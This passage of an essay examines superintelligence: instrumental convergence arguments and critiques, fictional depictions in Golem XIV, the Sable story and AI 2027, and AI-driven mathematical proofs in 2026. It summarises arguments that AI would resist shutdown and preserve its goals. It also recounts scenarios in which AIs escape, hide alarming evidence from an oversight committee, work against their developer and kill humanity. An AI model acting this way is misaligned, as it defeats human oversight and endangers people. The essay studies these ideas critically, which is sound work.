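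Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell from their limits whether a superintelligence could perform a particular feat, such as "curing" ageing, simulating a whole human brain, or restoring the climate and wildlife to their pre-industrial state. Nothing in the table clearly rules out a cure for ageing, and hydras, small freshwater animals, show almost no sign of ageing in laboratories. But that doesn't mean a treatment for people exists, or that a superintelligence would find it.

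We can infer more from the limits about how long such a feat would take. Suppose a superintelligence designs a treatment that should give people 20 more years of life. Without an accurate simulation of the body, or an early sign that reliably predicts lifespan, it would have to wait decades to confirm that the treatment works, however fast it could think.

### What most goals have in common

To predict what a superintelligence would try to do, we need to know something about its goals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes three ways to find out. If its designers succeed in giving it a particular goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal. If it began as a digital copy of a human brain, it may keep some of that person's motives. Even if we know almost nothing about its final goal, we may be able to predict some of the means it would use, because those means are useful for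 almost any goal.

The third method matters because Bostrom thinks we can't infer a system's goals from its intelligence. According to his orthogonality thesis, a system with almost any level of intelligence can have almost any final goal. A superintelligence might care only about calculating the digits of pi or counting the grains of sand on a beach.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro had already argued that advanced systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources "unless explicitly counteracted". His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) explains that the robot can't play if someone turns it off, so it should try to prevent that. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that the robot needs computing power and could use money for chess books and tutors, so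 it would have reason to seek both, though it cares about neither for its own sake.

Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. He lists five instrumental goals: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Keeping the same final goals is on the list because a system whose goal is to calculate digits of pi will probably calculate fewer of them if that goal changes.

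Even a modest goal might lead to an unlimited demand for resources. Suppose a system has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if checking has no downside and the system has no better use for its resources, it has no reason to stop.

Bostrom allows for many exceptions. Software that can copy itself may not try to preserve any particular copy. A system might change its goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain. Intelligence also isn't always worth the resources it uses. A young sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain.

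Bostrom acknowledges that the argument also predicts only what a system would find useful, not how the system would get it. A prediction that it will resist being switched off therefore doesn't show which precautions would work.

### Gallow's critique

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would probably help Gallow achieve his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Likewise, a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would gain nothing by stopping to collect resources or improve its own mind, because either would delay the delivery.

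To test the idea more generally, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, about whose desires we know nothing. Sia gives every possible outcome a value, and Gallow treats these values as random. No outcome is expected to be worth more than another, values above and below the average are equally likely, and knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the rest. Under these assumptions, Gallow proves that in any single decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two options. For example, if Sia can only take some resources or leave them, there is a 50% chance that it takes them.

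Gallow does find three biases when Sia has more options or faces a series of decisions. One is towards options that leave less to chance. The value of an option with only one possible outcome is a single random number, which may be very high or very low. If an option has four equally likely outcomes, its value is the average of four such numbers, which typically varies half as much. The option with one outcome is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst available. Gallow doubts that this favours self-improvement, because Sia can't be sure what it would choose once it was smarter.

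Random desires also bias Sia towards options that lead to more choices later. Suppose Sia knows that it will see ten prizes, one a day, and that the game ends when it takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, Sia lets the first one go nine times out of ten. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. Other things being equal, Sia is more likely to play, because playing can lead to further choices, so this bias isn't the same as wanting to survive.

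The remaining bias, toward keeping one's current desires, is the only one that matches an item on Bostrom's list. Suppose Sia will choose between two prizes tomorrow, and can change its desires beforehand so that it is certain to choose the first. If it keeps its desires, it can get whichever prize it now prefers. Sia compares three outcomes: the first prize with its old desires, the second prize with its old desires, and the first prize with new desires. If each is equally likely to be its favourite, Sia keeps its desires two times out of three.

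Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that the default result of creating a superintelligence is an existential catastrophe. An option can also be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. For example, people asked to pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either.

### Replies and further doubts

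Some defenders of the argument reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources so easily that even small benefits would justify the effort. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the drawbacks small assumes something about Sia's desires. His objection is fair if those desires are completely unknown. But if the goal is to deliver milk quickly, the drawback of a detour is the delay, and a more capable machine could make a useful detour in less time.

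A better reply is that nobody would build a system with random desires. Gallow's result resembles the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no method is better than another when every possible problem has equal weight. If every possible desire has equal weight, wanting resources is no more likely than wanting to avoid them. But developers train systems to do jobs such as running a business or writing software, and most of these jobs are easier with more money and computing power. Gallow accepts that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task, but he sets this aside because he is testing an argument that assumes nothing about the system's desires.

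The argument is therefore most useful when we know something about a system's goals. We can predict that a system told to earn as much money as possible over ten years will try to acquire resources and keep running. The prediction is much weaker for a system whose goal is to finish one small task and stop.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, reject one part of the argument, the claim that a rational agent must preserve its goals. Someone who stops wanting to learn the piano no longer has that goal, so they aren't failing to pursue a goal they have. One could reply that someone who still wants to learn can foresee that losing interest would stop them, and can take steps to keep their interest. Rationality may not require this, but a forecaster only needs to know whether advanced systems will plan this way.

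Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the two main kinds of account supports his conclusion about the danger of superintelligence. For example, if Omohundro's chess robot spends an hour earning money for chess books, it may play better than if it had done nothing but worse than if it had practiced, so whether earning money promotes good chess depends on the alternative.

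Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think the strength of convergence arguments is an open question. They also point out that wanting some power doesn't mean wanting enough to destroy humanity. Countries seek power but don't usually try to obliterate every rival, perhaps partly because they care at least a little about people elsewhere.

### Getting a cat into a carrier

Even if we knew what a superintelligence wanted, we might not know whether it could get it. In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on the website Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski imagines the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into a carrier. Hawking was far more intelligent than the cat and could have studied its behaviour for years, but he was almost completely paralysed and couldn't have made an unwilling cat go in. Cegłowski argues that an AI on a server would also lack a body, and might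 understand people no better than people understand cats.

Einstein could have picked the cat up, but he would have been using his strength rather than his intelligence. Cegłowski also mentions the Australian soldiers who hunted emus with machine guns in the 1930s. The birds scattered, and the soldiers gave up.

MIRI replies that Hawking could have trained the cat with rewards or hired help, as an AI with an internet connection could. People are also easier to influence than cats, because they understand language and will work for money. Today's AI also learns from an enormous amount of human writing, while Hawking had no writing by cats to learn from.

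These replies work by changing the task. Persuading a cat is hard, but paying someone to pick it up is easy for anyone who has money and a way to contact them. Cegłowski is right that success depends on the task and the resources available as well as on intelligence. If a superintelligence can't tamper with the draw in a fair lottery, its ticket is no more likely to win than anyone else's. A superintelligence that can only answer questions about chess has far fewer ways to influence events than one with a bank account.

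A single failure is also weak evidence about what happens over many attempts. MIRI points out that people once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. Intelligence helps most when there is time to learn from failure, although rats are still common after thousands of years of attempts to control them.

Cegłowski also thinks an AI might be unambitious. The smartest person he ever met was a roommate who did little except smoke cannabis and play *World of Warcraft*, which does show that high intelligence doesn't guarantee ambition. MIRI agrees that it may be possible to build systems with limited aims, but doubts that this will happen by default, because companies can make money from a system that solves a wide range of problems and have no similar reason to build one that only plays games.

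## Golem XIV, Sable and AI 2027 as attempts at depiction

Philosophers can argue about what a superintelligence would want without imagining one at work, but a storyteller has to decide what it does next. John W. Campbell told Vinge that nobody could write such a story. Writers have tried in three well-known works. In *Golem XIV*, which appeared in part in 1973 and in full in 1981, the Polish science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem lets the machine speak for itself. Yudkowsky and Soares devote one of the three parts of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) to a story about an AI called Sable. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the near future of AI month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the team's drafts in a livelier style.

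### A machine that lectures

In Lem's story, the US military builds a series of increasingly powerful computers to plan its wars. One of them, Golem XIV, loses interest in war and lectures to scientists instead. Two of the lectures make up most of the text. Lem surrounds them with documents by fictional humans, including instructions for visitors. The instructions warn that Golem has no personality in any sense people would understand, although it can behave as if it had one.

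Golem tells its listeners that it has to simplify its thoughts so they can follow. It has paused its own development so that it can still talk to people. In one lecture, it argues that evolution has produced worse and worse designs, since algae live directly on sunlight while the supposedly higher animals have to eat other organisms. In the other, it describes levels of intelligence with gaps between them. Another computer, Honest Annie, has reached a higher level than Golem and doesn't talk to people. Eventually Golem falls silent too, and the humans can only guess why.

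Readers can follow the argument about algae because a human being thought of it. Lem presents the lectures as a kind of translation, so he never has to show Golem's original thoughts, and the most advanced mind in the story never appears directly. This is a candid way for an author to handle his own limits, but it makes the portrait impossible to test. Readers can credit a lecture that seems brilliant to Golem's intelligence and excuse one that seems weak as a simplification. A professor talking to a six-year-old also has to simplify, so the need to simplify doesn't show how far the speaker is above the audience.

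### Sable and the Agents

The Sable story begins when a company called Galvanic finishes training Sable, a new reasoning model, and gives it a large set of mathematics problems. Sable has some abilities that the strongest real models lacked, such as reasoning in strings of numbers instead of words, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a note on a video version of the story. Sable escapes and builds up resources, and humanity eventually dies out after a global pandemic.

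*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AIs take over more and more of its research. China steals one of them, which intensifies its race with the United States. Researchers then find signs that a later system, Agent-4, is working against the company, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. The AIs come to run almost everything, and in 2030 they kill nearly all humans. In the other ending, the company slows down and switches to a safer way of building AI, and people stay in control.

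The table shows how the scenario describes its later systems up to the end of 2027, in the ending where the race continues.

| System | Date in the story | Copies and speed | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coder at 30 times human speed | Makes progress in AI algorithms 4 times faster |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed | Makes a year's progress in algorithms every week |
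| Agent-5 | November 2027 | 400,000 copies with a shared memory | Wins the trust of the committee and of senior officials |

Both teams admit that they can't foresee such events in detail. *Resources for Part II*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, states that the Sable story "isn't a prediction", whereas Kokotajlo and colleagues aim at "predictive accuracy", although they call the task impossible. They compare predicting what happens after their AIs surpass the best humans in most fields to guessing the moves of a much better chess player. They carry on because a story saying only that the AI found some way to win would lose much of its value.

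### Showing a mind without its thoughts

AI 2027 depicts Agent-5 mainly through its effects. Agent-5 knows what evidence would alarm the committee and makes sure that none of it appears, and the committee is delighted. AI 2027 never shows how Agent-5 worked this out, so writing the scenario didn't require knowing how.

Speed and numbers are also easy to depict, because they multiply abilities that readers already know. In AI 2027, Agent-3's enormous workforce speeds up progress only fourfold, since extra coders help less and less and the experiments still need computing power. Quality is much harder to depict. An individual copy of Agent-5 is supposed to be twice as far beyond the best human genius in AI research as that genius is beyond a typical OpenBrain scientist. This comparison is less precise than it sounds, because it requires an interval scale, and nobody has one for research talent.

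Where numbers can't convey the gap between humans and a superintelligence, authors compare it to the gap between animals and humans. In AI 2027, Agent-4 cares about what humanity wants about as much as most people care about what insects want. Yudkowsky and Soares use chimpanzees to make a similar point about ability. Such comparisons convey the size of the gap but don't describe the superintelligent mind. Someone who had met only chimpanzees, and knew that another species outclassed them, could not infer from this that the other species would invent insurance.

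### Whether a real system would do at least as well

The two stories from 2025 are deliberately restrained. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose an "especially slow and comprehensible" course of events. They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and skipped straight to superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues have Agent-5 do ordinary lobbying and office politics extremely well, without assuming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything.

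This restraint suggests a lower-bound argument. If human authors can think of a plan that works, a more intelligent system could use the same plan or find a better one, so it would do at least as well as the AI in the story. The argument is sound when the plan is a forced checkmate in chess.

But a forced checkmate works against every possible reply, and anyone can check it on the board. In a story, the author also writes the opponents' replies. If one member of OpenBrain's committee had changed sides, the vote would have been 5–5, and Agent-4 might have lost its chance.

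Every step also has to be feasible. Making a pathogen, for instance, takes equipment, materials and time, and even a brilliant design is useless if the organism doesn't behave as expected. Some steps in *AI 2027* rest on research that nobody has done. Agent-4 has to give Agent-5 goals that serve its own, which *AI 2027* describes as a difficult technical problem that Agent-4 can solve. The scenario sketches a method in which Agent-4 learns to understand tiny neural networks completely and then extends the technique to larger ones, but nobody knows whether this would work on a network the size of Agent-4.

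If any necessary step is impossible, the story sets no lower bound. A real system might still succeed another way, but the evidence for that would have to come from outside the story.

### Five likely steps, one unlikely story

Suppose a story has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones do. Every step is more likely than not, but the chance of the whole story is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. With ten such steps it is under 3%.

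Readers easily mistake a more detailed story for a more likely one, because details make it feel more real. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the following year. Another group judged the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave higher estimates, although the longer story can't be more likely than the break by itself.

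In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that every detail in their Sable story is another chance for it to be wrong. They set it close to the present partly to avoid inventing decades of other technology. They think the real future will be full of odd events that would look absurd in fiction, so they call their version "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, describes the same trade-off in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The team made its best guess on the big questions, such as when AI would automate research, and then had to fill in details that it considered unlikely. Lifland recalls giving the specific goals of the AIs in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

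Lifland points out that choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't solve the problem. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for any month is that it won't happen. A three-year story written this way would contain no such event, even though the chance of at least one in that time is about two in three. Lifland suspects that AI 2027 includes too few such events.

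The main reply to the five-step calculation is that a story can be unlikely while its ending is likely, because many other paths lead to the same ending. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest several other openings. In one, progress stalls for years until somebody finds a better algorithm. In another, there is no breakthrough, and AI gradually spreads through the economy until, one ordinary day, the AIs could push people aside if they acted together.

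The reply can make a large difference. With six independent paths, each with a 17% chance, the chance that at least one leads to the ending would be about 67%. If all six instead begin with the same 70% step and differ only in the other four, the chance falls to about 57%, and it can never exceed 70%, however many more paths someone adds.

So the important disagreements are about the steps the paths share. A review in Lawfare argues that the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Changing how Sable escapes or which company built it would not answer any of these questions.

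### The critics and the record so far

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for offering vague theory, parables and a long piece of fiction where readers would expect evidence. They answer that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book, and that the story only illustrates them. If so, mistakes in the story don't weaken the arguments, but a convincing story shouldn't make anyone more confident in them either. Yudkowsky and Soares invite doubters to write equally detailed stories of their own. In their experience, optimistic stories tend to make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless.

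Lifland's team similarly found, after trying for some time, that they couldn't write a happy ending to AI 2027 in which people had more than a few months to make the AI safe and the international politics seemed realistic to them. This is evidence about what the team finds believable, which is weaker than evidence about politics.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who often criticises AI forecasts, grants in *The "AI 2027" Scenario* that AI 2027 is very effective as fiction. Another critic objects in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* that many people read the scenario as a recommendation, and in particular as a warning about competition with China. Kokotajlo and colleagues state that they are not recommending either ending.

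AI 2027 responds to the charge that it is fiction by pointing out that people can check its predictions. Kokotajlo had used the same method in 2021, guessing one year at a time and building each guess on the last. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he says that reality was closer to that story than he had expected. More than a year before ChatGPT, he had predicted export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million.

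The first results for *AI 2027* were mixed. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the team's own review, put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the forecast pace. The best score on one coding test reached 74.5% by mid-2025, against a forecast of 85%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. The team got the 65% figure by averaging over categories, so that its many forecasts about computing power wouldn't dominate. A plain average gives 75%.

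By November 2026, the AI 2027 team thought that AI was speeding up AI progress more than their scenario had predicted for that date. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. In February, the team had judged AI's help with research to be behind schedule. Less than three months before the update, their own model had put the chance of a speed-up this large below 4%, even on its most aggressive settings. METR's estimate of the overall pace is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

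People outside the team have also compared the scenario with events. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had found it far-fetched, wrote a year later that many of its specific predictions looked "scarily close" to reality. In December 2026, Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised an analysis by *MIT Technology Review*. The analysis found the scenario largely right about the leading companies' revenue, spending on data centres, electricity use, and AI's skill at coding and hacking, but badly wrong about society, the economy and regulation. These errors matter for the lower-bound argument, which depends on the authors being right about how people respond.

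None of these comparisons yet tests AI 2027's depiction of a mind above the human level. Until the end of 2026, the scenario describes systems that still need human researchers, and people can check its forecasts against revenues and test scores. Agent-4, the first system whose individual copies are better at AI research than any human, doesn't appear until September 2027.

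## The AI mathematics of 2026, unforeseen but checkable

AI systems have already produced results that people had not managed to produce. For each result, one can ask whether anyone foresaw it, how people checked it, and whether they came to understand it.

An early case from Go is move 37 in the second of AlphaGo's five games against Lee Sedol, in March 2016. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals hardly ever played so early in a game. Some commentators thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo's network, which had learned partly from human games, estimated a chance of about one in 10,000 that a person would play there. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals later found reasons for the move, chiefly its influence over the centre of the board.

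A win is weak evidence that any single move was good, because a strong player can win despite a poor move. A surprising move isn't a sign of a superior mind either. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had rated about as unlikely as move 37, and he won.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether people can learn ideas that a machine found on its own. They searched the activity inside the network of AlphaZero, which had taught itself chess without human games, for patterns that went with particular plans. They discarded patterns that human games could account for and patterns that a weaker version of AlphaZero couldn't learn from examples. Four of the world's best grandmasters then tried to solve a set of positions, saw AlphaZero's choices for them, and tried a new set built on the same patterns.

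All four grandmasters did better on the new set, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. Each set had only 12 or 16 positions, so the smallest gain was one extra position, and there was no comparison group to show how much practice alone would have helped. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. Still, the grandmasters seem to have learned something from the moves without any explanation in words.

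### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that mathematics had its own move 37 in November 2026. The proof followed a run of other results. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, trace the run back to May, when AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years.

In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns polynomial formulas that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. It held that if the formulas stretch or shrink volumes by the same non-zero factor everywhere, other polynomials can always undo them. Any counterexample sends two different lists to the same result, so anyone who has the formulas and the two lists can check it with routine algebra. Several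 mathematicians verified the disproof, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

September's result was about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars, is to determine whether a flow that follows these equations and starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite somewhere within a finite time. Mathematicians call the second possibility blowup.

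A limit on the fluid's total energy isn't enough to prevent blowup. Suppose a swirl shrinks to half its width and doubles its speed. It fills an eighth of the volume with four times the energy per unit of volume, so it needs only half as much energy. The equations also allow everything to happen four times as fast at half the size. If the swirl could keep repeating this step, each step would take a quarter as long as the one before. All the steps together would take 4/3 as long as the first, so the speed would pass every limit within that time. The hard part was finding out whether any flow can do something like this, because friction within the fluid works against it.

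OpenAI's computer-checked proof shows that blowup can happen under a smooth outside force, which the official wording of the problem allows. Live Science (2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, or about a century of work for a single agent working continuously. In Bostrom's terms, the achievement may owe as much to speed and numbers as to quality.

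Experts disagreed mainly about where the method came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Alpöge, says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right that the methods match, specialists could recognise the main idea, even if the full proof was hard to read. Terence Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*, describes the next step, a proof that blowup can happen with no outside force. Buckmaster and Alpöge made this proof with heavy use of AI and released it on 20 November.

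### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz's post *New Math from OpenAI* says the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). That left nearly 400 for people to read. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the formal proofs and confirming that they were consistent, without understanding any of them.

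Later that month OpenAI released a computer-checked proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. It shows that the pure form of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another Millennium Prize problem, and the other half was still open in late November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it. A computer check of this kind confirms that the steps lead to a formal statement, but someone who knows the physics still has to judge whether the statement describes the theory physicists have in mind.

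*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, which isn't necessarily a measure of difficulty. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade, which is evidence against the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples.

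### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 37,607,912,018 prime numbers below a trillion, and a standard estimate is too high by only 38,263. Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 implies that, for primes up to any given number, the error stays within roughly the square root of that number, which here is a million. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, a formula closely tied to the primes. It says that every input that makes the function zero lies on one particular line, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

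In August Anthropic had asked Claude to try to prove this. Claude soon gave up and turned to the related problem of proving that as large a share of these zeros as possible is on the line. After 650 failed ideas, it raised the proven share from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic called the result an "unintended byproduct" of the original request. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said the AI seemed to have found a real new idea, but he saw "no pathway" from such methods to the hypothesis itself.

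Just over three months later, on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of a generalisation of it. According to Alpöge, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting and steered Claude towards a similar situation for the real problem. From there, Alpöge wrote, "Claude far outpaced me".

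The proof traps an error between two bounds. Its starting point resembles the fact that a whole number other than zero can't be smaller than 1 in size. The proof applies a far more elaborate version of this fact to a large family of functions, built by a chain of *m* steps. Let *r* stand for how far the primes stray from their expected pattern. One argument shows that a certain measure of the family is at most about *H* − *mr* + *e*₁, and another shows that it is at least about *H* − *e*₂. Here *H* is a huge quantity, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are leftover errors. Comparing the two gives

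*mr* ≤ *e*₁ + *e*₂

*H* has cancelled, so nobody has to calculate it. A longer chain puts a tighter limit on *r* but increases the errors, so the length has to balance the two. For a sum over primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of about √*X* steps. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, but then added, "what else could it be?"

### Checking, following and seeing why

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The code has no comments and contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Lean's small core, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from fixed logical rules. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it therefore doesn't matter how anyone found the proof.

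The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Volunteers had confirmed that the code compiled without errors and that several independent checkers accepted it. Two of these checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof. Other tools compared the final theorem with the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts had vetted beforehand. That comparison matters because a valid proof of a subtly different statement wouldn't prove the hypothesis.

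*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it, and would probably understand very little of it.

As of 22 November, according to Maier, nobody could explain the proof from end to end, and Alpöge admitted not having mastered large parts of it. Alpöge had drafted a prose explanation with Claude but decided it was too long to publish. The announcement put its length at over 250,000 pages, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke and that the real length was about 60,000.

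Shorter versions soon appeared. On 25 November a team at Anthropic released Lean code less than 1/200 the length of the original. Liu's *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) then gave an account for human readers that doesn't rely on the code.

| Version of the proof | Length |
|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean code | 17 million lines |
| Unpublished draft in prose | About 60,000 pages |
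| Anthropic's shortened Lean code | 76,000 lines |
| Liu's written proof | More than 550 pages |

Liu uses only results from the existing mathematical literature, which people had not known how to combine into this proof. Experts can now work through the argument section by section, which was impractical with the original code. This case therefore offers no evidence that there are truths humans cannot understand.

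A reader can follow every step of a proof without seeing why the theorem is true. A student could confirm that a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture works by multiplying out the formulas, and still have no idea where it came from or why one exists. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in computer-checked mathematics, on the Riemann hypothesis: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The two bounds on *r* give the outline of a reason. A specialist would also want to know which of the proof's many ingredients are necessary, and whether the same idea solves other problems.

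### What mathematicians want from a proof

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but said that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that companies harm mathematics by racing to solve famous problems as a benchmark. Tao had argued in a lecture that summer that mathematicians should put less emphasis on being the first to find proofs and more on digesting them. McBurnett quotes Tao's hope that each result will be "given its right proof rather than its first proof".

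De Toffoli and Duede go further, arguing that a formal proof nobody can read lacks two benefits of a traditional proof. Mathematicians can in principle check a traditional proof for themselves, so they don't have to take anyone's word for the theorem, and they can use its ideas elsewhere. De Toffoli and Duede admit that traditional proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, and that in practice mathematicians rely on each other's results in areas they don't know.

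"Empty triumph" is too harsh, though. Yates points out that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of those results are now theorems, even if nobody understands why the hypothesis is true. The complaint was also strongest when the only published version of the proof was 17 million lines long, and a proof that is unreadable in its first week may become readable later.

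Some mathematicians have found AI proofs illuminating. Maynard thought that the problem behind August's result had needed a new idea and seemed to have got one. The number theorist Youness Lamzouri was due to explain that result to a general mathematical audience in Bonn three weeks after Anthropic announced it, in a talk listed as *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that will explain the "new ideas" in the Riemann proof. Alpöge, a co-discoverer who works for Claude's developer and so is hardly a neutral judge, was in awe of Claude's contribution.

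### What the forecasters missed

Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. In July 2024, Quanta Magazine's *‘Sensational’ Proof Delivers New Insights Into Prime Numbers* reported that mathematicians had "no idea how to prove" it. *Sarnak's talk of April 15, 2026* (Knill, 2026) summarises a lecture in which the number theorist Peter Sarnak was optimistic that the hypothesis was true and hinted that AI could help to look for extreme cases, a much smaller role than finding the proof.

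In July 2026 the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was still in the 2040s, and just before the announcement it was about 2035. Mowshowitz notes that many forecasters don't update their forecasts, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still well after 2026.

In October, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found the same pattern more widely. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions, and the general public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more optimistic than most. He predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, would reach 32% by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

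These forecasters mostly misjudged the speed of progress. Everyone who predicted a FrontierMath score knew what the test was and didn't need to imagine a new kind of ability. The Riemann hypothesis was just as familiar. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls it the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Most mathematicians had also guessed the answer correctly.

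Maynard's comment in August was about a method, not about when a proof would come, and the later proof doesn't contradict it. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with a different piece of work, by OpenAI. An expert can be right that one method won't work without saying anything about how soon somebody will find another, though this is easy to forget when no other method is known.

The content of the proof surprised people, as most human proofs do. Anyone who could have predicted the chain of √*X* steps would already have had one of the main ideas, just as anyone who could predict a stronger chess player's moves could have found those moves themselves.

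People were worse at picturing how such a result would arrive, and even an accurate forecast of the date would not have prepared them for it. Since the 1970s, mathematicians had accepted computer-assisted proofs too long to read, but someone could usually explain the plan behind them. In November, volunteers certified a theorem within a day, while its discoverer still could not explain large parts of the argument.

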